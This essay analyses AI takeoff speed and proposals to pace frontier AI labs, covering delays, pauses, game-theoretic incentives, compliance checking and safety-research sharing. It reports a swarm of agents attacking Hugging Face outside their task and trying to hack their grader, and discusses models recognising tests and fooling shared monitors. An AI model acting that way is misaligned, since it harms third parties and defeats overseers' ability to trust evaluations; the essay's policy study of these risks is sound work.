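The AI Futures Project ran both of Anthropic's steps through its forecasting model. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the median results. The pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, although Lifland thinks the real delay would be slightly longer. The 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up throughout takeoff, would postpone a superhuman AI researcher by about two weeks, and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

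A six-week delay gains less than three days because the estimate assumes that Anthropic's other research and development continues. Its researchers can keep improving their methods, so the model that starts training in January should be better than the one that would have started in November. The company can also keep improving its existing models through reinforcement learning. This fits Kaplan's account of where progress comes from, and it is close to the case in the earlier table where only growth in computing power stops.

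The 14-day wait affects every generation of models and slows the feedback loop. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the model before. In the 14 days of waiting, the lab does as much work with the old model as it could have done in 9.3 days with the new one, so it loses 4.7 days. The total loss is two weeks after three generations and four weeks after six. The AI Futures Project's model is far more detailed, but this simple version gives delays of the same size.

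Several assumptions make the real effect uncertain, and probably smaller:

- For the longer legal waiting period, Lifland assumed that the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model, and called this generous. Anthropic's own wait covers only models that advance the frontier, so it could exempt many small improvements.
- The two-week and four-week figures require the wait to last through the whole of takeoff. Anthropic has promised only an experiment.
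- The figures are medians of very wide distributions, so the delay could easily be much shorter or longer.

A delay at one lab can also delay the world by a shorter time. If Anthropic reached a milestone four weeks later than planned, and OpenAI was two weeks behind Anthropic's original schedule, OpenAI would get there first and the world would have gained two weeks.

The effect of making a lab wait 14 days before using a new model for research depends on takeoff speed. In a three-year takeoff, a four-week delay is under 3% of the total time. But if a lab could train a better model every ten days, the next model would be ready before the lab could use the last one for research, and the waiting period would become the main limit on how fast the lab improved. The wait would do the most good then, but a lab with rivals close behind would also be most tempted to abandon it.

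The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) thinks the promise is almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he supposes that Anthropic's models will become too powerful for the company to stop after six more generations. Six waits of 14 days would then delay a catastrophe by only 84 days. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's call for pacing to slowing down to 50 km/h. After reading the new promise, he changed the 50 km/h to 85 km/h.

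Häggström's calculation credits Anthropic with too much delay, as he partly recognises, because it assumes that no progress happens during the waits. In the invented example, where research continues with the older model, six waits delay the lab by 28 days rather than 84. Häggström also objects on moral grounds that Amodei wants longer waits but won't adopt them unless competitors do too. He holds that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. This argument is persuasive if a delay at one lab would delay the catastrophe. But if a rival would cause the same catastrophe on the original date, the lab's delay achieves nothing unless it changes what the rival does.

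### Pausing to influence others

Anthropic argued in June that a unilateral pause could start immediately but would accomplish much less than a joint one. A unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" but wouldn't create the wider discussion the company thinks is missing. This is roughly right if the pause has no effect on anyone else, in which case the lab gains only what it can do before others catch up.

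Even a small chance of influencing a rival can determine whether a pause reduces risk. In the earlier example, a pause that cut the lab's chance of winning from 70% to 30% raised the total risk from 23% to 24%. The pause would instead lower the total risk if there were more than about a 7% chance that the rival would follow and cut its own risk from 30% to 10%. But if the rival saw an opening and took more risks, raising its own risk to 35%, the total would be 27.5%.

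In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving proposes a form of pause designed to get this benefit while losing little time. A frontier lab announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments. It moves the staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them. If the pause does not lead others to pause, the lab resumes training, so the most it can lose is the time it gives them to respond. A lab with a three-month lead could wait one month and still be ahead if nobody else paused.

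Irving also disputes the view that it would be easier to get a lab to promise to pause if others do. To keep such a promise, the company must interpret its rivals' behaviour and act on ambiguous evidence, which companies rarely do well. A lab that pauses alone can define the pause to suit its own teams and work out a shared definition with others later.

Scott Alexander opposes a broader campaign he calls SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness"). According to *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alexander would like a global pause but doubts that one will happen. Without one, he wants safety-minded companies and employees at the frontier, and they won't be there if they have all stopped or resigned. Mowshowitz calls this Alexander's best point. He still expects moderate forms of stopping to help on balance, even if no global pause follows, though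 he isn't sure. Irving's version avoids much of Alexander's objection because the lab keeps its staff and can return to the race.

A lab may not need to stay in first place to set an example. Amodei says that when job candidates choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies, he says, almost always become more interested in the practice. He thinks this works best for the leading company but also works to some extent for others. Mowshowitz (2026) takes this as a reason for Anthropic to accept second place, or a tie for first, instead of racing to lead (*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

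Some evidence suggests that others do follow. Anthropic committed on its own to give outside evaluators access similar to its employees', and Amodei notes that a White House accord later recommended similar steps for the whole industry. On the day he announced the pretraining delay, OpenAI's leaders published their own proposal for limits on superintelligence. But OpenAI had already delayed training in September, so it may have reached the same conclusion independently. And outside evaluators slow a lab far less than a pause does, so rivals' willingness to accept them is weak evidence that they would stop training.

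Lifland thinks the 14-day wait is worthwhile partly because it lets a lab practice this kind of pacing before the stakes are higher. Anthropic will have to decide which models count as advancing the frontier, stop its own researchers from using them, and find out how much it loses by waiting. If it publishes the answers, other labs and governments will be able to design a longer wait with less guesswork. Lifland would go much further and pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal.

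## Does takeoff speed make a joint slowdown easier or harder?

A fast takeoff gives AI labs a stronger reason to agree to slow down together, but it also makes the agreement harder to keep. If all the leading labs slow down, none has to fall behind the others. But each lab needs to believe that the others are really slowing down, and that it would not do better by carrying on in secret.

### Two games

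In a prisoner's dilemma, each lab gains by continuing whether or not the others slow down, so they all continue, although they would all be better off if they all slowed down. In an assurance game, each lab prefers to slow down if the others verifiably do so, and continues only because it expects them to continue. Good evidence about what rivals are doing can therefore be enough to produce a joint slowdown in an assurance game, but a prisoner's dilemma also requires penalties, because without them a lab would continue even if it knew its rival was slowing down.

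Suppose two labs split profits of 100 equally if both slow down or neither does. If only one slows down, it loses some of its share to the other. A disaster leaves both with nothing. In a gradual takeoff, the risk of disaster is 5% if both labs slow down, 15% if one does and 20% if neither does. In a fast takeoff, the risks are 10%, 40% and 50%. These numbers are invented. The table shows a lab's expected profit.

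| Takeoff | Share taken by continuing alone | Both slow | Continue alone | Both continue | Slow alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 10 | 47.5 | 51 | 40 | 34 |
| Fast | 10 | 45 | 36 | 25 | 24 |
| Fast, with a decisive prize | 40 | 45 | 54 | 25 | 6 |

The gradual takeoff is a prisoner's dilemma, because a lab can gain a little by continuing alone and the extra danger is small. In the fast takeoff, the danger is so much greater that a lab would rather slow down with its rival than beat it. That makes it an assurance game. The lab should slow down if it sees more than a 10% chance that its rival will too. But if finishing first brings a decisive advantage, the fast takeoff also becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and a lab that slows down alone loses almost everything. With these risks, the switch happens when the share a lab can take passes 25.

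Labs that agree about takeoff speed can therefore still have different incentives to slow down. If two labs both expect a fast takeoff, the one that doubts anyone could dominate the world afterwards has good reason to join a slowdown, while the one that expects the winner to take everything has good reason to pretend to join.

Inspectors can reduce the reward for cheating by catching it early. Suppose the cheating lab's gain in the last row builds up evenly during takeoff and stops when its rival notices. Inspectors then have to catch the lab before takeoff is 62.5% complete. That gives them seven and a half months in a one-year takeoff, but just over five weeks in a two-month one. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, with the company's cooperation, assessing how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

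A gradual takeoff also gives labs time to punish cheating. If inspectors check every three months for three years, a lab caught at the first check could lose its rivals' cooperation for the other 11 periods. That threat weakens towards the end, when there is little cooperation left to lose. If everyone knew which period was the last, each lab would have a reason to cheat in it, and therefore in the period before, and so on back to the start. Nobody knows exactly when takeoff will end, which weakens this incentive to cheat.

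### How positions changed in 2026

Early in 2026, Amodei wrote in an essay that even substantially slowing AI was "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if companies in democratic countries slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going, and that nobody had a way to enforce an agreement with them.

By July, he had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement in which 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies urged Washington to back international work on tools for pacing automated AI research. This is a much smaller request than asking for a slowdown. Other signatories included Kaplan and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao.

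In a comment published with the statement, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that nobody was willing to stop unilaterally, which one would expect in either game. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that labs may need to coordinate. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. It can be enough to start a slowdown in an assurance game, where fear of what others will do is the only obstacle, but it would change little in a prisoner's dilemma.

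In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower progress and gave two reasons for his change of mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked the AI hosting platform Hugging Face, although the attack had nothing to do with their task, and had tried to hack the system that graded them. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), California's attorney general says the attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted more than two days. The attack did little damage, but Amodei worried that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

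One of Amodei's two reasons, the acceleration, suggested that takeoff might be faster than he had thought. The other, the incident, was the kind of warning people hope for in a gradual takeoff, a frightening failure by a system too weak to do lasting harm. If progress had been much faster, the first swarm to misbehave might have been powerful enough to do lasting harm.

Amodei also thinks that extra time has become more useful. Slowing down made little sense to him in 2023, when models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. He compares studying alignment on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he still opposed stopping in November, when he called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

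Pachocki argued in early September that no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, notes that on the same day OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. A lab could call for a joint slowdown while continuing to automate research in either game, so doing both doesn't show that Pachocki was insincere.

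Leading labs endorsed pacing on 12 September. Labs later agreed, under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to establish standards and best practices for safety. Sam Altman described that commitment in a post quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). An agreement to establish standards does not yet limit how fast anyone can develop AI. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Altman presented three proposals the industry had discussed to OpenAI's employees. The article predicted that the company would soon learn how hard pacing is, even before trying to get every frontier developer to agree.

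A lab's public support for a joint slowdown is weak evidence that it would take part in one. A lab in a prisoner's dilemma wants its rivals to slow down even if it would not slow down itself, and it gives up nothing by saying so. Actions that weaken a lab's competitive position are better evidence. When OpenAI published its record of pretraining progress in November, Pachocki (2026) acknowledged in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that this gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood. The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI's leaders also say its September pause put the company at a real competitive disadvantage.

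The labs also have commercial reasons to want a joint slowdown. Frontier training is expensive, and a limit on every lab could save each one money without driving its customers to rivals. Expensive testing rules could keep out new competitors. Amodei says coordination would let labs do vital safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. OpenAI may also have wanted to look responsible, since California had sued it over its tests of autonomous agents six days before Pachocki's November proposal. However, Pachocki had called for a slowdown before that lawsuit, and a cap at the frontier would let trailing labs catch up with the leaders. A proposal can serve a lab's interests and still make the world safer, so it is more useful to ask what it would slow and who would verify compliance than why the lab proposed it.

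### What each tool would slow

| Tool | What it slows | A way around it | In a fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | Use of new models in research | Present one large advance as many small ones | Slows labs a lot, but they have more reason to break it |
| Cap on research computing | Experiments and automated researchers | Relabel capability research as something else | Weakens as algorithms improve, unless the cap keeps falling |
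| Limit on pretraining loss | The first stage of training | Worsen the score without weakening the model | Fails if later training is enough to automate research |
| Safety-case condition | Models that developers cannot show to be safe | Write a persuasive but mistaken case | Works only if labs must stop until a case succeeds |

Amodei wants the law to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before labs can use a much more capable new model to improve future models. A government agency could extend the wait. Lifland reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that such a rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians and rest on generous assumptions.

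As under Anthropic's 14-day wait, research can continue with the old model. If the new model would have made research k times as fast, a wait of w days costs the lab

w(1 − 1/k) days

A 75-day wait therefore delays a lab's research by 25 days if the new model would make research 1.5 times as fast, and by 60 days if it would make it five times as fast. The delay is longest when each generation speeds up research a lot, as it would in a fast takeoff. A lab would then also gain the most by breaking the rule.

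The rule needs to define what counts as a much more capable model. If it exempted improvements of 5%, a lab could make ten in a row and end up with a model 63% better without waiting. A lab could also use the new model in secret, for instance to suggest experiments that its researchers then present as their own. Outsiders would have trouble noticing this without access to the lab's internal records.

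The AI Futures Project prefers to cap how much computing power labs use for AI research and development, leaving the rest of their chips for uses such as serving customers. Experiments and automated researchers both run on chips, so a cap slows both, and therefore also slows the discovery of better algorithms. Labs can continue that discovery if only training runs are limited.

A fixed cap on research computing limits a lab less as its software improves. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab gets twice as much research out of each chip every six months. If a cap halves its research computing, the lab will be doing as much research as before within six months. To hold research at the lower level, the cap would have to halve again every six months. In a fast takeoff it might have to halve every few weeks, and regulators would need to know how quickly the lab's software was improving.

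A lab could evade the cap by labeling capability research as safety research, or by running experiments on the chips that serve its customers. Some research, such as studying why a model makes mistakes, is both capability and safety research, so inspectors would have to decide how to count it.

**Limits on pretraining loss.** Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Lower values of either mean better predictions. A model that gave the right token a 50% chance every time would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

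Pachocki proposes common limits, based on loss and other measurements, that labs would not cross until they could monitor AI well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI measures loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief reports that this loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and that models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Pachocki expects more transformative capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be.

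Replying in December, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the data but listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. One is that loss doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), adds that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. A limit on loss could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. OpenAI's own figures support this objection. Don't Worry About the Vase finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart, so a limit on loss might have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that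 time.

Kaplan's second objection is that a lab could easily make its loss look worse. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never used the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would give zero probability to some tokens that do occur. Auditors would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one, and it may be unclear whether an unusual training method is a trick at all.

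His third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice tasks that reward a model for good results, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. The limit could therefore move research towards a method with known safety problems.

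Comparing labs is another, probably smaller, difficulty. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, explains that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers their loss per token. As a made-up example, if two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900, the one that splits it into 1,000 tokens has a loss of 0.90 per token, while the one that splits it into 1,300 has a loss of 0.69. A simple limit on loss per token would therefore restrict Anthropic sooner than OpenAI, giving Anthropic both a commercial and a technical reason to object. Measuring loss per character would remove this distortion. Each lab also tests on its own code, but Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily make a shared test.

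In a fast takeoff, the limit's most serious weakness would be that it may not prevent labs from developing superhuman AI researchers. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough to become such researchers with further training, and that these could then probably build even smarter systems without crossing the limit. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, because a standard that covers part of the problem would give labs something to improve on.

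**Safety-case conditions.** A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Safety-case conditions would bar a lab from training or deploying a model above some level of capability until its safety and security measures had improved to match. Amodei wants the government to be able to block public releases and internal use of models that pose an unacceptable risk. These conditions target danger more directly than the other tools, and they need not slow a lab that can show its models are safe.

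It is hard to decide whether a case is good enough. Lifland supports giving the government this power, but thinks some judgments will be contested because the science of risk assessment is too immature. Pachocki expects more capable models to recognise tests more often and today's main methods of auditing alignment to get worse. A lab could then collect reassuring test results for a model that behaves differently in real use.

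In a fast takeoff, whether a joint slowdown works depends mostly on whether labs may continue while reviewers are deciding. If a lab may continue until someone shows that its model is dangerous, reviewers will always lag behind the lab's progress. If it must stop until it shows that the model is safe, this requirement could hold back even a very fast takeoff, though the lab would press reviewers very hard to approve its case.

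Alongside loss, Kaplan suggests tracking capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He thinks these measures could work together with Amodei's waiting period. Larsen and colleagues would limit research on pretraining algorithms as well as training runs, to stop an overhang of new methods from building up.

Almost every tool for slowing down leaves some overhang. After a waiting period, a lab has a better model ready to use, and after a computing cap, it can move its chips back to capability research. Larsen and colleagues argue that an overhang makes a slowdown harmful overall only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained. Regulators could also lift the limits gradually, which is realistic if the agreement lasts but not if it collapses because one lab cheats.

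If takeoff is fast, a waiting period combined with a falling cap on research computing looks most promising, because both slow the feedback loop. Loss limits and safety cases could add protection but would be a poor substitute. Lifland thinks even the 60–90 day wait is too short by itself, and two months is little time if reliable alignment is years away.

### Checking compliance

Amodei's plan begins with embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a lab with roughly the same access as employees. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. They would examine both the finished models and how the lab trains them, and would report incidents. An agreement between labs needs something like this, because people outside a lab cannot see most of the activities the agreement would restrict. Satellite photographs of a data centre, for example, don't show whether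 the lab is using its chips to answer customers' questions or to test new algorithms.

The Rupture Brief points out that neither Pachocki's proposal nor the November essay by OpenAI's leaders names an outside checker. Kaplan's reply does include embedded evaluators and independent testers. Without outside checkers, a lab could choose its own test, calculate its own score and decide whether it had broken the limit, which would not reassure a rival in an assurance game.

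Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a lab divides its computing power. These measurements suit the first two tools in the table better than loss does. Inspectors could compare AI's share of research before and during a waiting period, and use the division of computing power to enforce a cap. Anthropic has published its own figures, which could serve as a baseline because it expects them to shift if labs coordinate on pacing.

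METR's work at Anthropic shows that inspection can be difficult even with good access. Despite Anthropic's redactions, METR could share its main conclusions freely and disclose whether they depended on hidden evidence. But it found that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Redaction will be a problem for any joint slowdown, since the details that best prove a lab is keeping its promise may also help rivals catch up. Inspectors could see everything but tell other labs only whether the lab has complied. The other labs would then have to trust the inspectors' judgment, which would be easier if the rule were simple, such as a ban on using a named model for research, than if inspectors had to judge how fast research was going.

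In a fast takeoff, inspectors would have to be in place before it began, with access to live records and a clear rule about who can order a lab to stop. If takeoff lasted six months, a yearly audit could come too late.

### Competition law

Antitrust law usually prevents competing companies from agreeing to limit what they produce or develop. In 1969, the US government accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced air pollution, and they settled by promising not to do so. Citing safety does not reliably make such an agreement legal. In 1978, the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous buildings.

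A joint slowdown by AI labs would have a better purpose than the carmakers' alleged agreement, but it could take a similar form. Amodei acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination are legally challenging and will need government support. A law imposing the same waiting period on every lab would largely avoid the legal problem, because the labs would be obeying a rule rather than making a private agreement. It would also bind labs that did not want to join.

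Until then, labs can make separate public promises. Kaplan describes Pachocki's limits as something each lab could adopt individually. Separate promises are probably safer legally than a joint contract, though a court might still infer an agreement if the labs had settled the details together. They are also weaker, since each lab could withdraw its promise whenever it liked. That may be acceptable in an assurance game, where no lab wants to be the first to leave, but the promises would not last long in a prisoner's dilemma.

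A private agreement could take months to clear with regulators, and a new law could take longer. A lab that waits for clear signs of a fast takeoff before seeking permission will probably be too late.

### China and the time needed

Amodei believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if labs used the time for alignment. He would first coordinate companies in democratic countries, with government support, and then seek whatever agreement with China is possible while keeping export controls. These steps could overlap. The AI Futures Project thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. Lifland points out that the US lead over China is far shorter than that, so the slowdown would probably have to be international.

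Part of the disagreement is about how much safety research AI can do. If the remaining alignment problems would take ten years to solve at the present pace, labs would need two years if AI made the research five times as fast, but five years if AI only doubled its speed. These numbers are invented, and no good measurements exist to replace them. Lifland doubts that reliable alignment is only a year or two away, even with the help labs hope to get from AI.

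A slowdown of one or two years is longer than the US lead. Epoch AI found that Chinese models were seven months behind the frontier on average, so a 12-month slowdown in the United States alone could leave China ahead. The loss might be smaller because Chinese labs learn from American ones. If half of their progress depended on new American work (another invented figure), the 12 months would shrink the US lead by about six months, leaving the United States about one month ahead. Amodei's plan therefore depends on China slowing down as well, on export controls widening the gap, or on a much shorter delay being enough.

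The AI Futures Project favours an immediate pause, during which the United States would try very hard to negotiate with China. If China were determined to race anyway, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. The project's policy would then be close to Amodei's. They differ mainly over whether to pause before knowing how China will respond.

The US and Chinese governments have already had some contact. Amodei welcomes the White House's steps in September towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help both governments learn about dangerous failures, which would give each less reason to think the other was ignoring the risk, but it does not limit anyone's research.

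Takeoff speed matters more for a slowdown agreement between countries than for one between American labs, because the losing side has more to fear and no court can enforce the agreement. Negotiation is also slow. The first US–Soviet talks on limiting nuclear weapons took two and a half years to produce an agreement, which is as long as takeoff itself might last. Governments that expect takeoff within a few years would need to start negotiating now, before they can be sure how fast it will be.

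A three-month American pause would use up almost half of a seven-month lead over China. That would be worthwhile if it made a lasting agreement much more likely, but not if China kept going. Nobody has tried such a pause, so predictions of China's response rest mostly on guesses about its leaders' intentions.

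## When should a lab share safety research with rivals?

A lab can make a rival's AI safer by sharing its safety research, without slowing down or waiting for an agreement. This also protects the lab, which would suffer along with everyone else if the rival's system caused a disaster. But the research may help the rival catch up, or let it go faster at the same level of risk.

### What a lab can share

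People were already arguing in 2016 about which parts of AI research should be open (Krakovna, *Clopen AI*, 2016). The answer depends on what a lab would be giving away.

| What a lab shares | How it can lower risk | What it can give away |
|---|---|---|
| Safety methods, such as ways to monitor AI agents | Rivals make fewer mistakes | Some methods also make models more useful |
| Test results and incident reports | Rivals look for the same faults in their own systems | Details that help attackers or embarrass the lab |
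| Capability measurements | Governments and rivals can see how close takeoff is | How far ahead the lab is, and sometimes why |
| Models or code | Outsiders can study the system and improve it | Much of the lead |

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom argued that publishing science and code would make the race closer. If labs all have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in chips and data, so more of them can get near the frontier. The leader may then be unable to pause for safety work, even if the last part of that work can't begin until the rest of the system is finished. A small lead also rules out safety measures that make a system less effective, such as one that slows it a hundredfold.

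Openness helps small labs most when only one breakthrough is missing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that advanced AI requires ten key ideas, and that over some period a large lab has a 90% chance of finding each one and a small lab 50%. If each lab has to find all ten alone, the large lab has a 35% chance of success and the small one 0.1%. If the first nine are already public, the chances are 90% and 50%. The more labs are within reach of the last step, the more likely it is that one of them will take it without adequate safeguards, even if most small labs are careful.

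Openness also makes it harder for a small group to keep the benefits of advanced AI to itself. Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI. Bostrom accepts that this matters but thinks that, for someone trying to minimise the risk of extinction, the harm from a closer race probably outweighs it.

He is much more favourable to sharing safety techniques, and calls this "unambiguously good" if it doesn't reveal too much else. One reason is that outsiders may help more with safety than with capability. A lab that overestimates its model's abilities will soon find out, because it tests them constantly, but it can keep overestimating the model's safety for much longer. Outside researchers have less reason to share that optimism.

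Sharing safety methods risks giving every lab the same blind spot. Bostrom points out that AI systems built from the same code might all have the same flaw in their controls. Similarly, if all labs used one lab's monitor, a model that learned to fool it could fool every lab. A rival can reduce this risk by adding a shared method to its own precautions instead of replacing them with it.

### When safety research also improves capability

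Reinforcement learning from human feedback is probably the best-known safety method that also made AI more useful. People compare a model's answers, and the lab trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Christiano, Amodei and others at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version in 2017 as a way to give AI systems goals that are hard to write down. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. OpenAI used the same approach for ChatGPT, which it released later that year. Publishing the method helped other labs control their models, but it also helped them build competing products.

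Sharing other kinds of safety work does less to improve rivals' capabilities. Better protection against the theft of model weights doesn't make a model more capable, and neither does a test for whether it would help someone make a biological weapon. Monitoring is somewhere in between. A monitor that reliably catches an agent's mistakes makes the agent safer, but it also lets a lab trust the agent with longer and more valuable jobs, including capability research.

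A lab deciding whether to share a method could ask whether a rival that cared nothing about safety would still want it. If so, the rival will probably invent or copy it before long, so sharing it gives away some of the lab's lead and adds little safety. If not, the rival may ignore it even if the lab shares it. The best methods to share are often those that make an existing precaution less burdensome, because a moderately careful rival might then start using it.

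Making safety easier to achieve can also encourage a rival to move faster. A rival that was holding back a dangerous system may release it once it becomes somewhat safer, as in the model of risky technology races in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. A lab deciding whether to share a safety method therefore needs to estimate how the rival will respond as well as how well the method works.

### A worked example

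Suppose two labs are each 50% likely to win the race, and one of them, the giver, shares a safety method with its rival. If the giver wins, its system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. If the rival wins, the chance is 30% without the method and 20% with it. The method also makes the rival slightly faster, so sharing it lowers the giver's chance of winning to 48%. These numbers are invented. As in the race model used earlier, the giver values its own safe win at 1, the rival's safe win at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0.

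Without sharing, the giver's expected value is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 × (1 − e) = 0.80 − 0.35e

and with sharing it is

0.48 × 0.9 + 0.52 × 0.8 × (1 − e) = 0.848 − 0.416e

The last column of the table shows how far the giver's chance of winning could fall before sharing stopped being worthwhile.

| e | Value without sharing | Value with sharing | Largest acceptable fall in chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
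| 0.3 | 0.695 | 0.723 | 10 points |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.640 | 5 points |
| 0.7 | 0.555 | 0.557 | 2.3 points |
| 0.9 | 0.485 | 0.474 | 0.6 points |

The lab that shares the method gains if e is below about 0.73. Sharing cuts the total risk of disaster from 20% to 15.2% whatever the value of e, so a lab with a higher e would hold back a method that makes everyone safer, including its own staff. Its only reason would be that sharing lowers its chance of winning by two percentage points. If the method did not speed up the rival at all, sharing would be worthwhile at any e below 1.

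Now suppose the rival uses half the improvement to go faster. Its risk falls only to 25%, and the giver's chance of winning drops to 45%. The total risk is then about 18%, still lower than without sharing. But at e = 0.3, the giver's expected value is 0.694, very slightly less than if it had kept the method. If the rival used all the improvement to go faster, its risk would stay at 30%. With the giver's chance of winning still at 45%, the total risk would rise to 21%, so sharing would make the world more dangerous.

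A lab can guard against this by asking for something in return. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a deal in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. The deal can hold without outside enforcement because the laggard loses access to new discoveries if it cheats. When the benefit of being ahead is large, the deal works only if the laggard is neither too close nor too far behind. This is probably because a laggard close behind would rather try to win, while a leader far ahead has little need to trade for the laggard's restraint. An AI lab could similarly offer its best monitoring methods to rivals that agree to report incidents or admit outside inspectors.

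The example assumes that only the winner's system can cause a disaster, which suits a fast takeoff. In a gradual takeoff, both labs would probably have powerful systems in use for years. Suppose that either system could independently cause a disaster. The chance of avoiding disaster is then 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%, without sharing and 72% with it. At e = 0.9, sharing raises the giver's expected value from 0.347 to 0.383. Sharing is better at every value of e, because finishing first no longer protects the giver from the rival's mistakes.

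Rivals are also likely to spend too little on safety in this situation. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that two racing states become less careful as the loser's precautions matter more to the overall risk. Each state bears the full burden of its own precautions, but more of the benefit goes to its rival. A lab that gives away safety methods lowers that burden for its rival.

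### Should rivals know who is ahead?

Sharing capability measurements doesn't make anyone's system safer directly, but it can change how hard rivals race. In *Racing to the precipice*, the strongest performer always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager add luck. In their model, a state's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−mk))

where k is its lead in performance, after subtracting what it gives up for safety, and m is how decisive a small lead is. With a performance lead of 0.1, a state has a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, 62% if m is 5 and 88% if m is 20.

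When capabilities are public, states that discover they are far apart compete less, but those that discover they are close cut safety to get ahead. When m is low, cutting safety only slightly raises the chance of winning, so the first effect is larger and public information is safer than each state knowing only its own capability. Public information is more dangerous when m and enmity are both high. In the main example in Emery-Xu and colleagues, where enmity is 0.9, it becomes more dangerous once m exceeds about 6.

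Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with cases from the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the United States was far behind, and the country rushed to build more missiles. By the time it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The researchers think accurate information might have prevented this race. By contrast, the launch of Sputnik in 1957 accurately showed that the two countries were close, and the United States sped up its space programme.

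These cases fit the model but don't test it well. The United States responded to Khrushchev mainly by building more missiles, whereas states in the model respond by making a new technology less safe. For AI labs, the missile case is more useful as a warning about claims nobody can check. A lab that exaggerates its progress to impress investors may frighten its rivals into racing harder. A published measurement that outsiders have verified would be less likely to do so.

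Whether a fast takeoff makes small leads more decisive depends on what causes the takeoff. If a feedback loop reliably turns a one-month lead into an overwhelming advantage, telling rivals that the race is close could be dangerous. A small lead is less decisive if takeoff depends on a breakthrough that any good lab might make. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect small leads to become more decisive as a technology gets closer, because researchers become surer of what will work. American, German and Soviet physicists published important results on nuclear fission early in the race for the atomic bomb, but American scientists began to conceal theirs around 1940.

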